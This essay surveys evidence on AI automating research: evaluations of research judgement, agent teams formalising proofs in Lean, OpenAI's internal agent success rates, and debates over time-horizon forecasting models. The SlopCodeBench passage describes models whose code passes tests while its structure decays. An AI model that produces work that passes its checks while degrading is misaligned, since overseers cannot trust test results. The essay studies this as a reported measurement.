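Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE* to see which ones worked, so a low score can also mean that a model disagrees with the researchers for good reasons. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But models were also weaker than people on two different tests, designing evaluations and scoring arguments.

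Models do much better when they can test their judgement with quick experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each run ends after 40 hours of work on one graphics processor or 120 hours of clock time.

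At least two experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline. They measured how much less computation a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

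The final scores, however, show no acceleration: relative to the experts' results, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A slightly higher final score can greatly reduce the computation needed to match an expert if most of the progress comes early in a run. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly for 20 hours and then by only 5% over the next 20. A model that scores 5% higher throughout would match the expert's final result in 20 hours instead of 40, making it twice as efficient. That matters to an AI company short of computing power, but it does not necessarily mean that the model can do work that is twice as long.

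Jaffe and Sherburn's study shows that AI can exercise good judgement in some research. But they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, so the study doesn't show how well AI can choose a direction when results take months to arrive.

*TasteVal* starts with a problem that someone else has chosen, while *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using the literature available in 2025, and *IdeaTaste* compares these with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models could find the tasks and methods that a field would take up, but rarely the concrete approaches and research plans that researchers pursued.

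Checking whether AI proposals match later papers is an imperfect test, because a proposal could contain a good idea that everyone else missed. But in a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Overall, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the real papers on expected success. So the models were probably worse at choosing ideas that would work, and not just more original.

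### Whether checking matters more than the field

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly did not choose better questions.

The table sorts some of these results by field and by how easily someone can check the work.

| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
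|---|---|---|
| AI research | Kinniment and colleagues: models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. Jaffe and Sherburn: the best model beats experts at choosing experiments. | Newsroom America: METR's staff considered no AI-designed evaluation useful. Baig and colleagues: 60% agreement with experts, against 77% for people. |
| Other work | Tabarrok: 98% on physics problems. AISI: two models solve the hardest cyber range. | Hall and Myers: models mostly fail to choose better questions in political science. |

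The difference between the columns is much larger than between the rows, so how easily people can check a result seems to matter more than whether the work is AI research. But ease of checking is not a perfect guide, because models did well at designing a political-science study, which no computer can simply mark as right or wrong. Hard-to-check work involves many abilities, and some may improve much sooner than others.

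AI research may still have an advantage because many of its experiments are quick. If a researcher can test ten ideas overnight, choosing the best one in advance matters less. A medical researcher may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment works. But the advantage isn't unique to AI research, since a computer can check a formal mathematical proof almost at once. It is also smaller for the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat for every promising idea.

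AI companies also have a strong incentive to improve their models at AI research, and they have the code, experts and records of past experiments needed to make good training tasks. If they concentrate on this work, their effort could make horizons grow faster in AI research than elsewhere, so faster growth there would not show that long AI research projects are inherently easier.

Weak judgement could keep time horizons short on complete projects, even if models become excellent at coding, because longer projects usually involve more decisions about what to do next. Suppose a project succeeds only if an AI makes five such decisions correctly. An AI that is right 60% of the time would get all five right in about 8% of projects, and one that is right 77% of the time would do so in about 27%. Some wrong decisions in real projects can be reversed, and agreeing with experts is not the same as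 being right, but judgement could still become more important as projects get longer.

Even in the easier-to-check column, most results measure how good models are now, so they can't show whether AI research is accelerating more than other work. Models are clearly weaker in the harder-to-check column, but nobody knows whether they are also improving more slowly there. If they are improving at the same rate, their weaker judgement will delay the automation of long projects by a fixed time. If they are improving more slowly, the delay will grow as coding gets better.

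A better test would use AI research projects and projects from several other fields, matched for length and how hard their results are to check. Experts would have to grade many of these projects, and researchers would have to repeat the test with new models for long enough to see whether the doubling time was changing. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If long AI research projects depend heavily on such tasks, even a large inherent effect could be hard to detect in tests.

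## Long projects and everyday research tasks done by AI in practice

In autumn 2026, teams of AI agents finished mathematical projects that would have taken people years or centuries. In the same months, agents at OpenAI, working without help, failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These results, both from real work, seem to conflict. The mathematical projects are the closest thing so far to a direct test of chaining, in which an AI completes a very long project as a series of short pieces.

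### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which can't be broken down further. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

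Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked version of the theorem's proof. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

The agents started from a blueprint based on the published papers, so they did not have to plan the project from nothing. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have made the blueprint public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project had about 100 milestones, and the finished code contains 2.05 million declarations, most of them small definitions or statements with proofs.

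The agents' work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious problems that the team had to resolve. The largest concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team had to find a different approach from the one it had planned.

Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors. If all of them had worked eight hours a day for all 24 days, they would have put in about three work-years. They probably worked less than that during those days, but the blueprint and the software for running the agents also took work beforehand.

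Without AI, the labour would have been enormous. In November 2024, a participant in a Lean forum discussion (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024) thought the proof was so long that it would be hopeless to get people to do it, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. An earlier team, led by Georges Gonthier, took six years, until 2012, to produce a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 255-page part of the classification. At that pace, a team of the same size would need roughly 350 years for 15,000 pages. Better tools would have shortened this a lot, but the project would still have taken far longer than anything METR could time people doing.

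The method was not specific to one proof. Nine days after announcing the classification, the company released Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which turns a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of computer-checked code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. As with the classification, people had already found the proof, and the agents turned it into code that Lean would accept.

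The human effort required is easier to estimate here, because people had already started the work. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received a five-year grant of about £934,000 for the same theorem (Asher 2026, *Formalize everything, now!*). His project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s, so a complete version would have taken longer.

Even a five-year grant for one person would have paid for about 10,000 working hours. At eight hours a day, the researcher at Anthropic would have spent 88 hours on the project. Human direction therefore took less than 1% of the labour people would have needed, though the researcher may have made some of the most important decisions.

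### How far the proofs support chaining

Both projects are far longer than the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models. But a time horizon is based on a success rate, which can't be calculated from two finished projects alone. Companies announce the projects that work, and the public doesn't know how many similar ones they abandoned.

A project's total work is also weak evidence of how long each piece took. If a person needed an hour for each declaration in the classification (an invented figure), the whole would take about 1,000 work-years, but no piece would take more than an hour. METR intends the time horizon to count only serial labour, and many parts of the proof could proceed in parallel once the blueprint had stated what each had to prove.

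The pieces still had to fit together, and Lean mattered most here. If the agents had been allowed only one attempt at each declaration, they would have needed an error rate of about one in three million to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Lean rejects an invalid step, so the agent can try again before anything else depends on the mistake. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded half the time would need two attempts per statement on average, so its failures would add to the project's cost without ruining it.

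Lean brings the share of repaired mistakes in the earlier error-recovery formula close to 100% for errors of logic, which makes very long horizons possible. Much of that gain comes from the checker and would disappear in work without a comparable one.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that AI-written code needs some tests before a reader relies on it. These tests are far less work than reading 43 million lines of code, because the reader can focus on the final statement and the definitions behind it.

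Xena also gives an example of an error made without a checker. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Even in mathematics, automatic checking covers correctness much better than usefulness. Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not whether it is well organised or whether other people can build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI, but fear that a rush to formalise everything would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

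The two proofs show that chaining can work over very long projects when the goal is precise, the plan divides the work into pieces and a machine can reject bad pieces. They are much weaker evidence that AI can make the plan, because the agents had human proofs to follow and people were available when those proofs turned out to be wrong.

### A software example

In OpenAI's Performance Factory, AI agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. The system runs many small projects rather than one large one, but each has several stages. OpenAI says an alert starts an investigation, agents look for the cause, and an adversarial review tests their diagnosis. The next stage is fixing the problem, which the company calls the hard part.

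The number of results falls quickly along the way. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) collects the figures for just over three months, some of which VentureBeat first reported.

| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Investigations | more than 1,700 |
| Cause found | more than 600 |
| Fix proposed by agents | about 400 |
| Shipped fix influenced by or matching the agents' proposal | about 50 |
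| Agents' code shipped exactly as written | about 15 |

Agents found a cause in about 35% of investigations, but engineers shipped the agents' exact code in fewer than 1%. The second figure understates the agents' ability, because engineers may have had other reasons not to ship a correct fix, such as having already undone the change that caused the slowdown.

Work on making ChatGPT faster is harder to check automatically than work in Lean, so it may suit agents less well. A Lean proof that passes has met the main requirement. A computer can measure whether ChatGPT has become faster, but a good fix must also leave everything else working and be easy for engineers to maintain, which a speed test doesn't check.

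In long software projects, flaws can also accumulate while the tests still pass. Orlanski tested two early-2026 models on SlopCodeBench, in which a model extends its own program over successive steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.8% on the core tests but 21.5% in isolation, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 51.6% and 23.7%. Most of the passing solutions depended on the state of earlier steps.

The structure of both models' code decayed, but in different ways. Opus copied and pasted until the program sprawled, while Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Newer models may do better, but ordinary tests miss bad structure, which makes every later step harder, so a chain of agents can pass each test and still leave the next agent with a worse starting point.

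### How modest the changes were

The conjecture about long tasks requires only modest changes, and the software that turns one agent into a team looks modest. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes agent teams, a feature Anthropic added to its programming tool in February 2026. A user turns it on in a settings file, and a lead agent then assigns work to other agents, which research, debug and build in parallel. Users had already been building similar setups with their own tools.

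The Performance Factory has four main parts: a service that tracks tasks, a loop that assigns them, agents running in the cloud, and notifications that wake an agent when something changes. Most of this is ordinary software engineering.

But models also improved between February and the completion of the two proofs. In 2024, according to Asher, the best AI systems scored about 2% on the FrontierMath benchmark, and formalising one serious theorem took people several years. Even well-organised teams of agents would have been of little use with those models. Better models probably let agents produce the pieces of each proof, and the team software then let them combine those pieces.

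This is roughly what the conjecture predicts, though only for work that can be checked almost entirely automatically. Once agents could do the pieces, moving from projects of a few years to much larger ones took more agents, more computing power and a good blueprint, but apparently no new kind of model. A cleaner test would give the same projects to an older model with the newer team software, and to the newer model working alone. If the older model failed even in a team, the progress would be mostly due to better models.

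People still do much of the planning in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy and Claude carrying out the work. Agents working this way can take part in a project that lasts years without planning years ahead.

### Everyday research at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were affecting the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, sorted by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need.

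The last two columns of the next table are rough conversions into time horizons. They are based on METR's curve and on task lengths of 2.8 hours for the first range and 5.7 hours for the second, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
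| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about a third in seven months, but it is a much less reliable estimate because it lies far outside the range of the data. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

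The effect of task length also weakened. Doubling the length doubled the odds of failure in March, but multiplied them by about 1.6 in October. This resembles the flattening Lifland expects before horizons become infinite, but OpenAI's agents were below the necessary 50% success rate in both ranges.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure changes in ability alone. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned what agents were good at and assigned more of it, while the figures would understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder tasks.

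Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length ranges in October. Tasks in the two categories may also differ in length, but a single time horizon for AI research clearly doesn't capture a lot of this variation.

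Agents could do considerably more with some human help. Using OpenAI's earlier figures, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a small part of what the agents did.

Researchers evidently find agents useful despite the failures. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. An agent that finishes only some tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they can quickly spot the bad results.

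Google found a smaller overall effect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development did not accelerate significantly end-to-end. Some of the work was becoming automated, but people remained involved. Naam's comparison of the two companies implies, from Google's figures, that Gemini 4 Argon's 80% time horizon on Google's internal tasks is about nine minutes.

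### Naam's critique

Naam argues that these figures discredit forecasts based on METR's measurements. His main evidence is the two ratios mentioned earlier. He used ECI scores to estimate the horizons of the companies' models on METR's tests, and at 80% success these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

For the best model available on 1 September, the same method gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about nine minutes). The OpenAI estimate is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's success rates.

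Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecast horizons did. He attributes the difference to the fact that benchmark tasks must be ones a machine can mark, which excludes much of the messiness of real work.

In an addendum, he addresses three objections to the comparison: that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

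The choice of index seems to matter. METR's measurement for the best public models, published the day before Naam's essay, was 27 hours at 50% success. With the usual fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, that would be about five and a half hours at 80% success. Naam's estimate for the best model is about five times higher. If the ECI conversion is too high by the same factor for OpenAI's and Google's models, the ratios of 33 and 41 fall to about 7 and 8. This correction is rough because METR used newer tasks and the dates differ, but it would still leave a substantial gap.

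The objection about Anthropic applies mainly to the larger ratios, which compare the best model from any company with OpenAI's and Google's internal results. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's models with the same models' estimated horizons on METR's tests, so another company's lead cannot explain them. Anthropic's models might still do much better on everyday research, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Naam strongly criticises Anthropic for not releasing task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

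Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent for a result that the data cannot provide, or leave out something the agent needs to know. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80%. If 15% were impossible, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's curve would have its 80% horizon fall from about five and a half hours to one hour. Its 50% horizon would fall by a smaller proportion, from 27 hours to 18.

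Impossible tasks make the internal 80% horizon a poor measure of growth, because it could stay very short while models became much better at the possible ones. But impossible tasks cannot explain most of the failures at OpenAI. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, agents would still have completed only 58% of the others in October.

### How both results can be true

Some of the gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. METR uses the times of people new to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to someone who already works there. On one small set of repairs, METR's newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might therefore count as 15 to 54 hours by METR's standard.

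The next table shows what METR's curve predicts for a model with a 27-hour horizon if newcomers take 1, 5 or 18 times as long as OpenAI's researchers.

| Estimated length | Actual success in October | Predicted, same time | Predicted, 5 times as long | Predicted, 18 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 46% | 87% | 64% | 37% |
| 4–8 hours | 35% | 79% | 49% | 24% |

The actual results fall between the last two columns in both ranges. The difference in human time could therefore explain the whole gap at these lengths if OpenAI's agents were about as capable as the best public models and the range of 5 to 18 applied to its research. Neither assumption is certain. If both hold, Naam could be right about how little agents do unaided, and METR's measurements could also be roughly right on their own scale.

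This conversion helps with tasks of a few hours but does not explain how agents completed projects of many work-years. The precise goal and the automatic check are more important in explaining those. An agent formalising a proof knows what it has to prove, and Lean checks whether the proof is correct. Researchers' requests are often less precise. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to find out why a model got worse at a certain kind of question. The agent then has to decide what would count as an explanation, and a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed.

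Retrying also helps less when nobody checks the work, because a failure that goes unnoticed gets no second attempt. If someone could recognise every failure, an agent that completes 46% of tasks could in principle finish most of the rest by trying again, although the agent often fails for the same reason each time, as it did on METR's tests. If nobody caught the mistakes, a chain of five such tasks that all had to be right would succeed only about 2% of the time.

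How much of the surrounding system an agent has to understand may matter as much as whether a test exists. Agents completed only a quarter of the tasks involving code that serves a model, even though researchers can run that code and measure its speed. They completed more than three quarters of the tasks that involved watching a training run, although these require more interpretation. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, while an agent watching a run can often succeed by noticing that something looks wrong and reporting it.

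AI companies could make more of their research resemble the proofs by writing clearer specifications, keeping better records and building automatic tests. Where this works, agents might go from short tasks to very long projects with little further improvement in the models. But people would first have to do much of the work of making those tasks precise, unless models learned to do that too.

OpenAI's data could eventually show whether AI success on ordinary research tasks is also becoming less dependent on task length. The company would need to add tasks that take several days or weeks, and keep the mix of tasks steady from month to month. If the success rate on week-long tasks then rose quickly towards the rate on day-long tasks, while both stayed well above 50%, horizons on real research would be growing much faster than they have so far. In October, OpenAI's agents could not reliably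 complete even four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

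## Forecasting models and their record

Forecasters have to choose a growth curve for time horizons, although no test or company record can yet show which curve is right for projects that last months. In the best-known forecasting models, this choice can move the date when AI fully automates coding by several years. These models also assume that AI will speed up its own development, so an early date can come from the curve, the speed-up, or both.

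### The *AI 2027* timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that does the coding for AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power. The forecast appeared alongside the scenario *AI 2027* and explained why the scenario's team found 2027 plausible.

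Their simpler method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which at first doubles every 4.5 months. It stops at the time horizon each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed with the best engineers, but raised this to ten years for tasks and human times like METR's.

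Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland said on AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave it similar weight to exponential growth because he knew of little empirical support for it and many people disagreed.

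The next table shows when each curve, starting in March 2025, reaches the two forecasters' targets without any help from AI in research.

| Curve | Month and a half (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing (d = 1.1) | early 2031 | early 2039 |
| Exponential (d = 1) | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
| Superexponential (d = 0.9) | summer 2027 | spring 2028 |

The superexponential curve reaches Lifland's target three years earlier than the exponential curve does, but Jurkovic's only about 15 months earlier, because Lifland's target is longer and so the acceleration speeds up more doublings.

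The model's own dates were earlier because it also included AI speeding up research. With Lifland's median values, it gave January 2027 for the superexponential curve and September 2028 for the exponential one, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Without AI's help, and with about three months added for the model's other adjustments, the dates would have been mid-2028 and mid-2031. AI research labour therefore brought the date forward by about a year and a half on the superexponential curve and almost three years on the exponential one, which is roughly as much difference as the choice of curve made.

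Part of that saving came from a programming error. Lifland had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway from the start to the superhuman coder, the figure should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note that the error had made the median date about nine months too early.

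Their second method started from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses in its time-horizon tests. They estimated when AI would match the best people on it, and then how many more months of progress it would take to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates for the steps in this second stage add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, of which longer time horizons account for 18. The rest covers steps such as working without ready-made tests, handling large codebases and becoming faster and cheaper. The growth curve therefore mattered less in this method. It gave Lifland a median of 2028, compared with 2027 from the first method.

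His actual forecast allowed for things the models left out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy, and had a median of 2030. Jurkovic's median was 2028.

### titotal's objections and the reply

titotal's critique of June 2025 concentrated on the superexponential curve. The model drew most of its inputs from wide ranges, but it fixed the 10% reduction at a single value and gave little reason for it. To show how much this mattered, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, and the other had reached only a few months by then.

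Another objection was that the starting horizon had little effect on the forecast. When one reader changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder. This happens because the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and d. titotal took the result as a sign that the curve described AI progress poorly.

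titotal also doubted the main conceptual reason for choosing the curve. The *AI 2027* team had suggested that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the numbers agree with a 10% reduction. But titotal thought that an amateur following tutorials could do many week-long programming jobs, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Language models also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

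The last major objection was that the model described the past badly. When run backwards to 2022, it implied that AI was slowing research to 0.6 times its speed without AI. With that effect included, the superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier measurements.

The forecasters replied in December 2025. They agreed that the model matched past data poorly and traced much of the mismatch to the programming error. The corrected curve fitted better, though they admitted this was partly luck because they had not checked the fit before publication. Corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, together with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

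They answered the nanosecond example by saying that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, a much weaker AI must take longer than 4.5 months to double its horizon. With d at 0.9, a doubling time of 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon implies about ten months at a 3.5-second horizon. This is a good defence of the formula, but the forecast then requires knowing how difficulty changes across the whole range of task lengths, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

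The forecasters still defended superexponential growth, and thought they should have given it a probability above 45%, mainly because of the two conceptual arguments. They agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for it.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's next model, published at the end of December 2025, plots time horizons against effective compute and lets each forecaster choose d. The model counts an AI as an Automated Coder once its time horizon reaches a length that the forecaster also chooses.

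A separate part of the model calculates how quickly effective compute grows as companies enlarge their training runs and research makes their software more efficient. The amount of research depends on human labour, AI labour, computing power for experiments and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI increases the labour and improves the taste, which speeds up further improvements. Each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more research in the model.

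This structure separates the inherent effect from the feedback loop. A forecaster can either set d to 1 or remove AI research labour, leaving the other unchanged, and see how the date changes.

### How Lifland chose d

Lifland now puts the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%. This covers a wide range of values for d, some of which would differ little from exponential growth in practice. A doubling becomes half as hard as the first after about 69 doublings if d is 0.99, but after about eight if d is 0.92, Lifland's median in the December model.

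Lifland based the median mostly on his intuitions about long tasks. From his experience of coding, he expected the acceleration to become substantial when tasks take between weeks and months. A four-month project seemed to him to need much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, while he saw less of a difference between a four-hour task and a one-hour task.

This is close to the conjecture about weeks and years of real work, but a constant d does not describe it well. Lifland found that the formula made growth accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones, but no other formula he tried was as simple and fitted his intuitions better. He also rejected values of d as low as 0.7, which fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive. His value of 0.92 is therefore a compromise, and a curve that stayed exponential up to a few weeks and then bent sharply upward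 would be closer to what he believes.

Kokotajlo also preferred the superexponential curve for theoretical reasons. In December 2025, however, he leaned against the view that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of that curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some he had no theoretical reason to expect to be superexponential, and the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a plausible cause of the speed-up. He still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the final rise towards an infinite horizon had begun.

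### Objections from readers

A physicist commenting on the post, which the AI Futures Project hosted, called superexponential trends "unphysical", arguing that exponential growth is much more common and that no finite system can have infinite ability. The physicist estimated that a software engineer does about ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman.

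Kokotajlo agreed that exponentials are generally more common, but thought METR's measure was a special case because it compares AI with people. He pointed to a simple model, which the physicist restated in symbols. Suppose that a person's progress on a task after t hours is h₀ + h·t and an AI's is a₀ + a·t. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but the person improves faster. The person catches up after

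t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

The AI's horizon is the time the person takes to catch up. If the AI starts ten points ahead and gains half a point an hour, while the person gains one point an hour, the horizon is 20 hours. If the AI's rate rises to three quarters of a point, the horizon is 40 hours. Once the AI gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite, even though the AI's starting lead and rate of gain are both finite.

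The model resolves the objection about finite systems, but it does not show that growth will be superexponential before the last step. If the gap between the two rates halves with each new AI, the horizon doubles each time, which is exponential growth. The physicist also said that progress is not a straight line. Extra computing time usually helps an AI less and less, and eventually stops helping. People reach limits too, so the important question is whether the AI's limit is higher than theirs.

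Another reader compared AI with computer chips. Better computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades, yet the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially and no faster. This argument concerns the feedback loop, not d. It shows that a technology can contribute to its own development without its progress speeding up, if improvements become harder as it advances.

### How much depends on d

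With the December model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of values, chosen to make the model match *AI 2027*, changing d from 0.85 to 1 delays superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa noted that changing d alone could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The effect is so large partly because growth in computing power and research staff slows in the model. If an Automated Coder does not arrive in the next few years, each further increase in effective compute takes longer. A higher d requires more of these increases, and the extra ones come in the slower years.

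The starting pace also matters. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI Futures Project found that assuming purely exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When the doubling time was set to about four months, the rate measured since 2024, the exponential model reached it in 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure this comparison was fair, because someone who believes in exponential growth has a different idea of what a long time horizon means and might set a different threshold for an Automated Coder.

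Forecasters disagree widely about that target. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, and Lifland thought about 125 years. Kokotajlo lowered his figure to one year in April. The next table shows how much this disagreement matters at different values of d. It starts from an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours in November 2026 (a fifth of the 27-hour horizon at 50%) and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, and it assumes effective compute grows at a steady rate.

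| d | Months to one work-year | Months to 125 work-years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 56 | 25 |
| 0.92 | 23 | 33 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

If a forecaster expects strong acceleration, it hardly matters which horizon they consider long enough, because the curve passes all the candidates within a few months. Under exponential growth, that choice changes the forecast date by about two years. The table also shows that, at the present pace, the choice of d matters less than it seemed to in 2025. Even without acceleration, the horizon would reach Lifland's very demanding target in 2031.

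### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The December model gave later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*, although Lifland had doubled his weight on superexponential growth. With his median values, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project divided the five-year change as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI research labour before full automation of coding | about 2 years |
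| Slower growth in computing power and human staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | about 1 year |
| New estimates of other values, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

The largest change came from modelling research more realistically. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. It left out that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. In its authors' revised view, most of *AI 2027*'s excess speed had therefore come from the feedback loop, and very little from the assumption about long tasks.

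With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

### A model without time horizons

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa presented a forecasting model that does not use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. It tracks the growth of computing power, the progress of algorithms and the share of AI research that AI can do. If computing power and algorithms keep advancing at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

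In most simulations of Kwa's smaller model, AI became 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output became 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa concluded that existing trends in computing power and automation would probably produce extremely powerful AI, even without the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the larger model.

Kwa left out time horizons because they seemed too poorly defined to determine d. He suspected that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates much more. A commenter doubted this, since uplift is also hard to measure. The commenter also thought the model was far too confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. After discussion, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasting by the end of 2026.

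The simpler model treats research taste and programming as one skill, so it cannot be used to predict how fast progress would be after AI had overtaken the best researchers (METR, 2026). It also leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy. But all of the acceleration in the model comes from automating research, which shows that a forecaster can expect very fast progress without believing that long tasks become relatively easier.

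### The forecasts during 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time because of METR's revised tasks and the strong new models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Outside the tests, Anthropic's coding tool had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

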